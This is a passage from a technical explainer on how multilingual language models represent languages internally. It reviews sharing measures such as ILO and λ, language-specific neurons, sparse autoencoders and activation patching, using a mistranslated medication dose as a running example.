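- **ANC** (average neuron-wise correlation) takes each of the d numbers in the hidden state separately. It correlates the English values of that number with the Spanish ones across all sentences, ignores the sign, and averages the d results.

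The other two use the hidden states of single tokens, with 10,000 tokens from each language.

- **GMM dominance per token**, written λ, is the share of tokens whose hidden state fits another language's Gaussian cloud better than its own.
- **ILO** (interlingual local overlap) is based on each token's five nearest neighbours. B is the share of a language's tokens that have at least three other languages among their neighbours, and R is the share of the other languages that appear at least once. A language's score is 2BR/(B + R), and the model's score is the average over languages.

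All four measures are supposed to be high when languages share representations, but they are sensitive to different things. ANC, for example, compares hidden states one dimension at a time, so rotating them could change the ANC score even if the model's outputs stayed the same.

### Why XGLM-4.5B scored 0.03 and 0.44

The measures can diverge widely, as they do for XGLM-4.5B, which the table compares with three other models. The second-to-last column gives the average cosine between random hidden states, and the last gives a transfer score. To calculate this score, Holmström and colleagues trained each model further on five tasks in English and averaged its results on the same tasks in other languages.

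| Model | λ | ILO | CKA | ANC | Average cosine | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

XGLM-4.5B shares representations between languages no more than OPT-6.7B does when measured by λ, but slightly more than BLOOM-7.1B does when measured by ILO. Its transfer score is much closer to BLOOM's than to OPT's, which is evidence for ILO over λ. If every language appeared somewhere among every other language's neighbours, an ILO of 0.44 would mean that about 28% of tokens had at least three other languages among their five nearest neighbours.

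The two scores can both be correct. Suppose words are points on a plane, where horizontal position stands for meaning and height for language. English words lie at height 0 and Spanish words at height 0.1. "Tablet" and *tableta* are both at horizontal position 0, and "day" and *día* are both at 5. The nearest neighbour of *tableta* is then "tablet", so a measure based on neighbours indicates sharing. But height alone identifies the language of every word, so a measure of how well the languages separate indicates no sharing. XGLM's hidden states may be arranged in roughly this way, with the same meanings close together and a small but consistent difference between languages.

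### Language information outside the main directions

The high λ scores are more misleading than the low ones. Before fitting the clouds, the λ procedure uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the hidden states vary most. It keeps enough of them to cover 98% of the total variation and discards the rest.

How much this discards depends on the model. At its peak-sharing layer, XGLM-4.5B needed 1,702 of its 2,048 directions. Qwen3-8B needed only 2 of 4,096, the minimum the procedure allows, and every other model with a high λ also needed only 2. Two directions can be enough when a few numbers in the hidden state vary far more than the rest. Belrose and colleagues describe two such numbers in Pythia 12B that dominate the variation from an early layer onwards.

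Holmström and colleagues then trained simple probes to identify the language of a hidden state, using either the directions that PCA kept or the ones it discarded. At the layers where λ was high, probes using the kept directions did no better than chance (10% for ten languages), while probes using the discarded directions were 96–99% accurate. The hidden states still contained language information, but λ did not measure it.

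This makes Qwen3-8B's score of 0.90 less impressive. Random guessing among ten languages would be wrong 90% of the time, so λ should be about 0.90 when PCA has removed all information about language. A probe given the full hidden state identified the language at least 96% of the time at every layer of every model, so Qwen3-8B and XGLM-4.5B barely differ by that measure.

The geometric probe in Bayazit and colleagues' study also starts by using PCA to keep 98% of the variation. None of their models is among the 21 here, so PCA did not necessarily discard language information in them. But if it did in some, part of the language mixing measured in early layers could be a product of the method.

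CKA is unreliable for a related reason. It was between 0.58 and 0.73 for all 21 models, so it hardly distinguished a mostly English model from a multilingual one. The more likely cause seems to be a few directions with very large variation. Holmström and colleagues instead blame the direction that all hidden states share, but CKA subtracts the average first, which removes anything constant. ILO was more robust, since subtracting the average hidden state changed each model's peak ILO by at most 0.01.

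Anisotropy does not seem to harm the models themselves. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic and had the strongest transfer.

### Do the measures predict transfer?

A useful measure of sharing should be higher in models that carry skills over from English to other languages. Holmström and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the models match and 0 if they are unrelated.

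| Measure | Correlation with transfer | After allowing for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | Chance of the within-family result if there were no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 1.4% |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 40% |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 5.6% |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 93% |

The last column comes from a test of whether the correlation merely reflects differences between families. If Qwen3 models have both more sharing and better transfer than OPT models, the cause could be almost anything about how their developers trained them. The researchers shuffled the transfer scores within each family 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled correlation was at least as high as the real one. Only ILO passed this test. Leaving out OPT lowered ILO's correlation to 0.78, still the highest of the four, and ANC's to 0.64.

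This makes ILO the best of the four measures, but the published scores suggest a problem with the within-family test. In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ILO ranks the models in order of size. Larger models also tend to transfer better, so within these families the test cannot distinguish an effect of sharing from an effect of size. The control for size does not fully solve this, because it pools all 21 models.

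XGLM is the only family where ILO and size diverge, and its correlation between ILO and transfer is −0.10. XGLM-7.5B has the family's lowest ILO, 0.24, and its highest transfer score, about 0.60. Each family has at most five models, so one unusual model can greatly change the correlation. Still, the model that shows λ's failure so clearly is also an XGLM model, so both measures predict poorly in this family.

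ILO does better when languages are compared within a single model. In 20 of the 21 models, languages with higher ILO tended to have better transfer, with a median correlation of 0.68. Controlling for each language's token overlap with English barely changed the result, so shared spelling was not the main reason for it. For ANC and CKA, a language's match with English predicted its transfer better than its match with the other languages did, which makes sense because the models learned the tasks in English.

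Based on these tests, Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO and advise reporting anisotropy alongside any such score, but they do not call ILO a validated measure of sharing. Their results are correlations, so something else, such as more varied training data, could cause both high ILO and good transfer. All ten languages tested have plenty of text, so ILO may not work for languages with little text, where reliable measurements would be most useful.

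### Sudden changes during training

The two problems with λ, discarded directions and scores near chance, also affect what the measures seem to show about training. In BLOOM-1.1B, λ rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, which Holmström and colleagues describe as an abrupt transition to sharing. BLOOM-560M, about half the size, never made this transition. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the similarly small Qwen3-0.6B has a λ of 0.92. In SmolLM3, λ was already 0.81 at the first checkpoint, and a late training stage focused on reasoning widened the range with high λ from 22 to 30 layers.

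Instruction tuning had an even larger effect on BLOOM-560M, raising its λ from 0.21 to 0.84. But the number of directions needed to cover 98% of the variation also fell, from 20 to 2. According to the researchers, λ would jump when PCA began to discard the language information, even if the languages had not come closer together. ILO, which is better evidence here, rose from 0.25 to 0.37. This suggests that sharing did increase, but much less than λ implies. ILO also rose more gradually than λ across BLOOM's training checkpoints.

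Developers who want to know when two languages became linked should therefore not rely on λ alone. After a sudden jump in λ, they could look for a change in the training data at that point, even though the main change was in the shape of the hidden states.

### Looking for the eleven tablets

Suppose the engineer at the clinic applies the logit lens to the hidden state at *tableta* and finds that "once" has a high probability in the middle layers. This would not show that she has found the error, because the English adverb "once" also expresses the right dose. If the model behaves like Llama-2, its middle layers may favour the English word even on prompts where it goes on to write *una vez*. The English adverb and the Spanish numeral are the same token, so the logit lens cannot show which of them the hidden state is close to.

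She would learn more by comparing the failing prompt with a similar one that comes out right, and by checking other words too. If "eleven" or "11" became likely in the middle layers of the failing run only, the number was probably wrong before the model put it into Spanish. If both runs favoured "one" or "single" and differed only in the last few layers, the error probably arose when the model put the dose into Spanish. She could also use the layer where the runs diverge to decide where to look next.

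Neither pattern would establish the cause. The logit lens misses whatever does not line up with the output matrix, so the wrong number could be present in earlier layers without "eleven" showing up in the lens's output. Holmström and colleagues' probes could identify the language at every layer, but that does not mean the model used the same information to predict a word. Finding the error in the state after layer 25 would not show which earlier head or MLP had introduced it.

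A model-wide score such as ILO would help even less. It averages over thousands of tokens, so a model that shares representations very well overall could still handle this phrase badly. High sharing isn't necessarily reassuring either, because a shared representation can spread a mistake to several languages.

These measurements can give the engineer a specific hypothesis, such as that the last few layers fail to replace "once" with *una*. To test it, she would have to change the hidden state, for instance by activation patching, which copies in a state from the correct run, and see whether the dose changes.

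## Searching single neurons and sparse features

Copying a whole hidden state from a correct run into the clinic's failing one would change thousands of numbers, so even if the dose came out right, the engineer wouldn't know which numbers mattered. She could instead target single MLP neurons that fire mainly on Spanish text, or features extracted from the hidden state at *tableta*. Both methods have worked better for finding what makes a model write in Spanish than for finding what makes its Spanish output correct.

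### Neurons that fire mainly in one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a search method that many later studies adopted. They ran Llama-2 on Wikipedia text in seven languages, using 100 million tokens for each, and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. Let p_k be the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron fires. Dividing by the sum over all L languages gives

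q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_L)

and the neuron's score is the entropy of these numbers:

LAPE = −(q_1 log q_1 + q_2 log q_2 + … + q_L log q_L)

LAPE (language activation probability entropy) is low if a neuron fires mostly in one or two languages and highest if it fires equally often in all of them. The table shows the calculation for two invented neurons.

| | English | Spanish | French | Korean | Japanese | LAPE |
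|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective neuron, p | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| Selective neuron, q | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.74 |
| General neuron, p | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 | |
| General neuron, q | 0.200 | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.193 | 0.187 | 1.61 |

Both neurons fire on 64% of Spanish tokens, so a search for neurons often active in Spanish would pick both. Ranking by LAPE picks only the selective one, because the general neuron's score is almost exactly log 5, the maximum for five languages.

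The division also hides how active a neuron is. A neuron that fired 80 times less often than the selective one in every language would have the same LAPE but be active on only 0.8% of Spanish tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and required p_k to exceed a threshold (0.515 for the largest Llama-2 model).

The result depends on these settings and on the languages tested. If the selective neuron also fired on 64% of Portuguese tokens, adding Portuguese to the test would raise its LAPE from 0.74 to 1.10. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varies the cut-off from the lowest 1% to the lowest 5%. A "Spanish neuron" may not be exclusive to Spanish, because a neuron that several languages share still counts as specific to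 each of them if its score is low enough (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, 2025).

### Switching the neurons off and on

Tang and colleagues identified roughly 23,000 of Llama-2 70B's 2.29 million or so neurons as language-specific. Only 836 were specific to English, compared with about 5,000–6,000 for each of the other languages. About 7,000 were in the second layer and over 1,000 in each of the last four, but layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each.

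To test what these neurons do, the researchers set their activations to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The table shows the average ratings for four of the languages.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
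| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Each language did worst when its own neurons were switched off, and switching off random neurons made little difference. But switching off the French neurons hurt Spanish almost as much as switching off the Spanish ones, so an engineer who disabled Spanish neurons to fix the dose could expect French to get worse too.

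Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their language neurons, which Tang and colleagues attributed to shared characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies LAPE to both neurons and sparse features and makes the broader claim in its title. If that is right, some "language neurons" actually respond to script and would be little help in separating Spanish from English, which share a script.

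Switching neurons on reduced language confusion, in which a model replies in the wrong language. Llama-2 often did this, so Tang and colleagues raised the activation of the neurons for the required language to its average level in that language. The share of replies in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 79% to 100% for Japanese. Answer quality improved in most languages but fell slightly in Vietnamese. The method would not help with the eleven tablets, because the clinic's model already writes in Spanish.

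### An attempt to help weaker languages

If these neurons support a language, adjusting them might make a model better at tasks in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, using Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion). They trained each model in English on textual entailment (the XNLI benchmark) and on answering questions about a passage (XQuAD), then tested it in other languages. During the test, they set each of the target language's neurons to a fixed value, such as zero or the neuron's average activation in that language.

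The table gives results for neurons selected with LAPE. The entailment figures are percentages of correct labels, and the question figures are percentages of answers that matched the reference exactly.

| Task and language | Llama, unchanged | Llama, average | Llama, zero | Nemo, unchanged | Nemo, average | Nemo, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 79.2 |
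| Entailment, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 74.9 |
| Entailment, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| Questions, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 | 39 | 42 | 13 |
| Questions, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 | 38 | 35 | 22 |
| Questions, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 | 47 | 24 | 14 |

Gains were small and inconsistent, and some losses were severe. A second selection method, which doesn't compare languages, raised Llama's score on Chinese questions from 56 to 61 but lowered Mistral Nemo's from 47 to 46. Further training of the language-specific neurons did not help either. Llama's entailment scores stayed at about 80% in Vietnamese, 75% in Hindi and 70% in Urdu, and training random neurons gave similar results.

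Mondal and colleagues also argue that setting a neuron's activation to zero is a poor way to switch it off, because it made the models worse at predicting text without doing much harm on the tasks. Their figures show little harm on entailment, but zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered every question-answering score in the table.

They suggest that the adjustments failed because the neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that fires mostly on Vietnamese text might also help detect whether two sentences contradict each other, and fixing its activation would erase that contribution. They did not test this explanation, and there is a simpler one. Suppose a neuron affects only Spanish text, with an activation of 3 on verbs and 0 on other words. Setting it to 1 everywhere would erase the distinction between verbs and other words, even though the neuron is not polysemantic.

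The two studies are compatible, because writing in Vietnamese and judging Vietnamese sentences are different abilities, and the entailment task only requires choosing one of three labels. Also, switching off a part that a skill depends on can destroy the skill even if turning that part up does not improve it. In reply to Mondal and colleagues, *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) looks instead at neurons that languages share, and uses them to choose a bridge language for each weaker language.

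### Neurons that move hidden states

Tezuka and Inoue (2025) propose in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* that some language-specific neurons move the hidden state from one region to another. On this view, neurons in the early and middle layers move it from a region specific to the input language into one that languages share, and neurons in later layers move it into a region for the output language.

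They scored each neuron by how much closer it brings the hidden state to the centre of the region it is supposed to move towards:

score = average of [cos(h + A + a·v, C) − cos(h + A, C)]

Here h + A is the hidden state after the attention step, a is the neuron's activation, v is the list of numbers it adds, and C is the centre of the target region. For example, if h + A is (1, 3), C lies along (1, 0) and the neuron adds (2, 0), the cosine rises from 0.32 to 0.71, so this text contributes 0.39 to the neuron's score.

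Tezuka and Inoue switched off the 1,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B (about 0.2% of the total) that did most to move text towards the shared region. Normally, a sentence's hidden state in the middle layers is closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence. This difference shrank sharply without these neurons, but switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

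They then asked the model factual questions and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one. The table covers questions on which the unchanged model scored above 0.5.

| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the unchanged model | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without the transfer neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change without 1,000 random neurons | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

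Tezuka and Inoue conclude that transfer neurons are essential for reasoning. In their plots, Dutch and Italian stay close to English in every layer, while Japanese and Korean start far away. If the neurons matter because they move text towards the shared region, removing them should reduce performance most in Japanese and Korean, but those languages showed the smallest drop. The neurons may do some more general job, or Japanese and Korean answers may depend less on the shared region.

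Random neurons are also a weak control, since most of them probably add little to the hidden state. Neurons that move the state just as far in another direction would be a better control. The study cannot show whether English is the pivot language, because Tezuka and Inoue assumed that the shared region is centred on English when they calculated C.

Their evidence does help explain Tang and colleagues' neurons. The later-layer neurons that moved text most strongly towards a language also tended to fire mainly on that language, especially for Japanese. Most of the earlier-layer ones were much less selective, so LAPE would miss them. This suggests many language-specific neurons help turn a result into Spanish or Japanese, which is one of the steps where *once* could have replaced *una vez*.

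### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to get around polysemantic neurons by looking for directions in the hidden state instead. They train a separate autoencoder for each layer and leave the language model unchanged. Each autoencoder works in two steps.

1. The encoder turns the hidden state h into a long list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc). Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, give 16 to 128 times the length of h as typical, which for 4,096 numbers means about 65,000 to 524,000 features.
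2. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from those strengths, ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two lists of offsets to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_M)

where M is the number of features. The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second makes every active feature costly, so that most are zero on any given token. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "plural noun".

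The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. Suppose the hidden state is exactly 2 times the direction of a single feature, and let f be the estimated strength. The loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the autoencoder gives 1.8 instead of the correct value, 2. Gated autoencoders reduce this bias by computing which features are active separately from how strong they are. Top-K autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features.

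### Features for one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched public dictionaries of features from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the features by their average activation in one language minus their average across nine others. For most languages, one feature stood out clearly.

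A feature can score high for one language even if it is almost as strong in another. For example, a feature with a strength of 10 in Spanish, 9 in Portuguese and 0 in the other eight languages would score 9 for Spanish. In several layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

How strongly the features activate depends on context as well as on the words themselves. Deng and colleagues replaced the final noun in sentences with its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish beginning, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature more strongly than they did alone, and their own language's feature less. For the clinic, a strong Spanish feature at *once* would therefore not rule out a stray English word, because the Spanish sentence around it could activate the feature anyway.

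To test whether the model uses these features, they removed the feature's direction d, scaled to length 1, from the hidden state:

h′ = h − (d · h)d

Removing the top two features for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on other languages. In some layers, removing two French features together harmed French more than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. For Spanish and Japanese, the combined effect was roughly equal to that sum. Some of the damage may come from disturbing other features that overlap with the removed ones because of superposition.

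Deng and colleagues also used the features to control the output language. The usual method adds a steering vector, the difference between the average hidden states of two languages, at every token. Their version adds it only at tokens where the features of the language to be replaced are active, and in three layers instead of one. It made the model continue a text in the intended language more often than the usual method in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, and did less damage to other languages in 25. The success rate rose from 82.2% to 96.2% for Spanish in Gemma 2 9B, but fell from 84.7% to 71.9% for Chinese in Gemma 2 2B.

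### Grammar shared between languages

A feature could also represent the same thing in many languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features for grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense. They trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and of Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages.

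For each property and language, they trained a probe to predict the property from the hidden state and estimated which features most influenced the probe. The top 32 features overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

When the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy for Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a small number of very widely shared features. But the model might not use the same features when it generates text.

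In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues set one feature, such as the one for plural, to a high or low value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the corresponding property in the translation, for example from singular to plural, and rarely changed the others. But they had to choose the features by hand and tune the values, which were usually outside the normal range, and some settings produced nonsense. Some features with a strong effect on a probe also had no similar effect on the text the model wrote.

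The clinic's engineer could still use a shared plural feature as a test, because *una vez* is singular and *once veces* is plural. If the feature is active at *tableta* in the failing run but not in a similar run with correct output, the model was probably already going to write "eleven times" before it wrote *once*. If the feature is inactive in both runs, the model may have written *once* first and then made *veces* plural to agree.

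### What a dictionary can miss

A dictionary never reproduces the hidden state exactly, and an error can lie in the part it misses. In the clinic's prompt, *once* leads *una* by only 0.2. Suppose the missing part of the final hidden state contributes 0.3 to that lead. Replacing the state with the dictionary's reconstruction would put *una* ahead by 0.1 and remove the error, although no feature in the dictionary had caused it. Brinkmann and colleagues avoided this by adding the missing part back whenever they changed a feature, but that leaves any fault in the missing part unchanged. Zhang and colleagues warn that even small reconstruction errors may accumulate and change the model's behavior.

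A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several narrower ones. A small dictionary might have a single feature for dose instructions, while a larger one might have separate features for English and Spanish dose instructions. The same model would then appear to share the concept across languages only when analyzed with the small dictionary, so a count of shared features depends partly on dictionary size.

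Features can also absorb one another. Zhang and colleagues describe broad, frequent features crowding out specific, rare ones, but the penalty can also favour the specific feature. Suppose the hidden state for "eleven" is n + e, where n and e are perpendicular unit vectors representing "number" and "eleven". A dictionary containing n and e needs both at strength 1, giving a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary containing n and the merged direction (n + e)/√2 needs only the merged direction, at strength √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "number" feature is inactive on "eleven". An engineer who saw no number feature at *once* might wrongly conclude that the model had not treated it as a number.

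Both of those dictionaries can rebuild the state perfectly. Many different dictionaries rebuild real hidden states almost equally well, and two training runs that start from different random weights can produce different dictionaries. Before concluding that a feature caused the error in the dose, an engineer should therefore check whether a second dictionary contains a feature with nearly the same direction and the same effect.

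Language bias is perhaps the most serious weakness for multilingual work. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. A Spanish expression that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 25 times, so training would be unlikely to produce a feature for it. The autoencoder would have to reconstruct the model's internal state from features learned from other, mostly English text, which could make the model's representation of the expression look more like English than it is.

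Brinkmann and colleagues checked that their autoencoders also worked well on other languages, but good reconstruction does not rule this out. They found similar overlap in Llama 3 and Aya-23, and took this as evidence that a model can learn shared grammar without a balanced mix of languages. But both models' autoencoders were trained on the same mostly English text, which could have made the models look more alike. Deng and colleagues also list the lack of carefully chosen multilingual training data as a limitation of their autoencoders, and recommend training new ones on such data.

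Newer designs such as BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders aim to reconstruct hidden states more accurately and give better control over how many features are active, but training them on the same text does not remove the language bias. Features may also not be the best tool for changing a model's behaviour. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AxBench, in which simple methods such as adding the difference between two average hidden states outperformed sparse autoencoders. Deng and colleagues' method is consistent with that finding, since it uses features only to decide where to intervene and makes the change with an ordinary steering vector.

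## Copying activations from successful runs into failing ones

Suppose the clinic's model gets the dose wrong for tablets but right for capsules. An engineer can copy a hidden state from the correct run into the failing one and see whether the output changes from *once* to *una*. Researchers call this activation patching. Unlike a probe or the logit lens, it can show that a hidden state affects the output.

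### How a patch works

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that would look like this for the clinic.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. The failing prompt is "Take one tablet once a day", which the model has translated as far as *Tome una tableta*. The successful prompt has "capsule" and *Tome una cápsula* instead.
2. Run the successful prompt and save its hidden states.
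3. Run the failing prompt, but after one layer, say layer 20, replace the hidden state at *tableta* with the saved one from *cápsula*. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the scores of *una* and *once* with those from the unpatched failing run.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

The two runs of the failing prompt differ only in the copied state, so that state must have caused any change in the output. A probe cannot show causation, because it may detect information that the model does not use.

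Patching the final position after the last layer always works, because the model computes the next word from that state alone. The useful result is the earliest layer at which the patch works. If it works at layer 20 but not at layer 19, the state at *cápsula* contains enough information to produce *una* by layer 20. The model may have computed the dose earlier, at another position, and moved it to *cápsula* in layer 20.

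The choice of prompts determines what a patch can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that deal with language. Both of the clinic's prompts call for Spanish output, so patching between them would miss whatever sets the output language.

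The direction of copying also matters. Suppose the model needs two heads to produce *una*, and both go wrong in the failing run. Copying just one head's output from the successful run would not fix the dose, but copying just one faulty output into the successful run would break it. If one working head is enough, the results are reversed. Copying from success to failure therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer, and copying from failure to success tests whether it is necessary. Other heads can also compensate for a damaged one, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they compensated for about 70% of the loss.

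Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between two tokens' scores instead of a probability. Adding 2 to a token's score raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%, so the same contribution can look large or negligible depending on the starting probability. The score difference can also mislead, so the engineer should check both scores separately. In the clinic's failing run, *once* leads by 0.2, which a patch could erase simply by damaging the model. Zhang and Nanda found that changing the measure, or the way of creating the failing prompt, could change conclusions about which components matter (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023).

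Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing activations or adding noise to them can push a model into states it never normally reaches. Copying activations from a real prompt reduces this problem, although the patched run still combines activations that would not normally occur together.

### Changing the word and the language separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether a model represents a concept separately from the language it is expressed in. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations followed by a word to translate. In a typical pair, one prompt asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the German–Italian prompt into the French–Chinese prompt, one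 layer at a time, for 200 such pairs.

| Patched layer | Most likely output | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | nothing |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) | the language |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) | the language and the concept |

By layer 12, the state at the last token determined the output language, and a few layers later it also determined the concept. This could mean that the model combines a language-neutral concept with a separate signal for the output language, or that it translates directly from a German-specific representation of "book" into Italian.

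To separate them, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and every later one. This made the model write "book" in Chinese, so they had changed the concept and kept the language. Both explanations predict this. They then replaced the single copied state with an average over prompts that translated "book" between various languages, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages. If each state is the sum of a shared concept c and a language part l, the average of k states is

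c + (l₁ + l₂ + … + l_k)/k

and the concept survives intact. If the model had only language-specific concepts, the average should be a muddle that it could not translate. In fact the average made the correct Chinese word more likely than a single state did. Averaging over five prompts with the same language pair gave no such improvement, so averaging alone does not explain it.

Dumas and colleagues found the same benefit in several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Llama 2 could also write a good definition of a concept from the concept's averaged state. But they tested only simple concepts that are easy to picture, and they note that language and concept may still be entangled in subtler ways. The average would also work if each state contained a large shared part and a smaller part specific to the language.

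Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B and checked whole words, whereas Dumas and colleagues had checked only first tokens. For most language pairs, patching was about as accurate as ordinary translation or better, even early in training. But native speakers examined the outputs and found that some of the apparent gains did not come from better translation. For example, the French *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and patching changed the translation from "avocado" to "attorney", the answer in the test data. Averaging favours whichever meaning the languages share, so it would favour the wrong meaning of *avocat* in a recipe.

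The paper's other example resembles the clinic's error. The unpatched model copied the French *tour* into English, where it is also a word, but wrote "tower" when given the averaged state. *Once* is a word in both English and Spanish, so the engineer could average the states for "once" from prompts that translate it into French, Korean and other languages, and patch the result into the failing run. If the model then wrote *una vez*, the original state at "once" would probably be part of the problem.

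Körner and colleagues also patched states from a single prompt with the same pair of languages as the failing one. Accuracy was similar to or below that of ordinary translation, which suggests that the patch did not completely overwrite the original word's information.

### The same sentence translated well and badly

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied why a model translates a sentence well in one direction and badly in another, which neither of the previous studies did. They worked mainly with Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They used collections that contain the same sentences in many languages, so they could compare directions on the same sentence. For example, the model might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. They selected 22 pairs of directions. For each pair, they kept the sentences whose automatic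 quality score was above one threshold in the better direction and below a second, lower threshold in the worse direction.

They copied the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the colon after the name of the target language, from the successful run into the failing one. Each test changed one state in one layer, and only while the model produced the first token of its translation. An improvement could then have several causes, so they compared four donors, meaning sources for the new state:

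- **Matched:** the state from the successful translation of the same sentence.
- **Shuffled:** the state from the successful translation of a different sentence.
- **Mean:** the average state over all the successful translations in that pair of directions.
- **Mean difference:** the average successful state minus the average failing state, added to the failing run's own state.

Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has length 0.71. Qian and Scherrer therefore rescaled the mean donor to the usual length, so that a weak result could not be due to reduced length.

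### English at layers 15 to 16

In six of the 22 pairs, only the successful direction translated into English. The table shows the gains in chrF++ over the unpatched output. This metric scores how much the characters and words of an output overlap with those of the English reference translation, from 0 to 100.

| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
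| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, patching from any donor raised the score by less than 2 points. The gain at layer 16 came mostly from a switch to English. The shuffled donor, which came from a different sentence, worked as well as the matched donor, so the patch was not supplying a better understanding of the sentence. The output could still resemble the right translation because the source sentence remained in the prompt, where later layers and tokens could attend to it.

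A shuffled state still carries the content of some sentence, which might have an effect of its own. The mean donor is the same for every sentence and still causes the switch, so the switch does not depend on any particular sentence's content. Adding the mean difference, which is also the same for every sentence, causes the switch while leaving the failing run's own state in place, so that state does not need to be erased.

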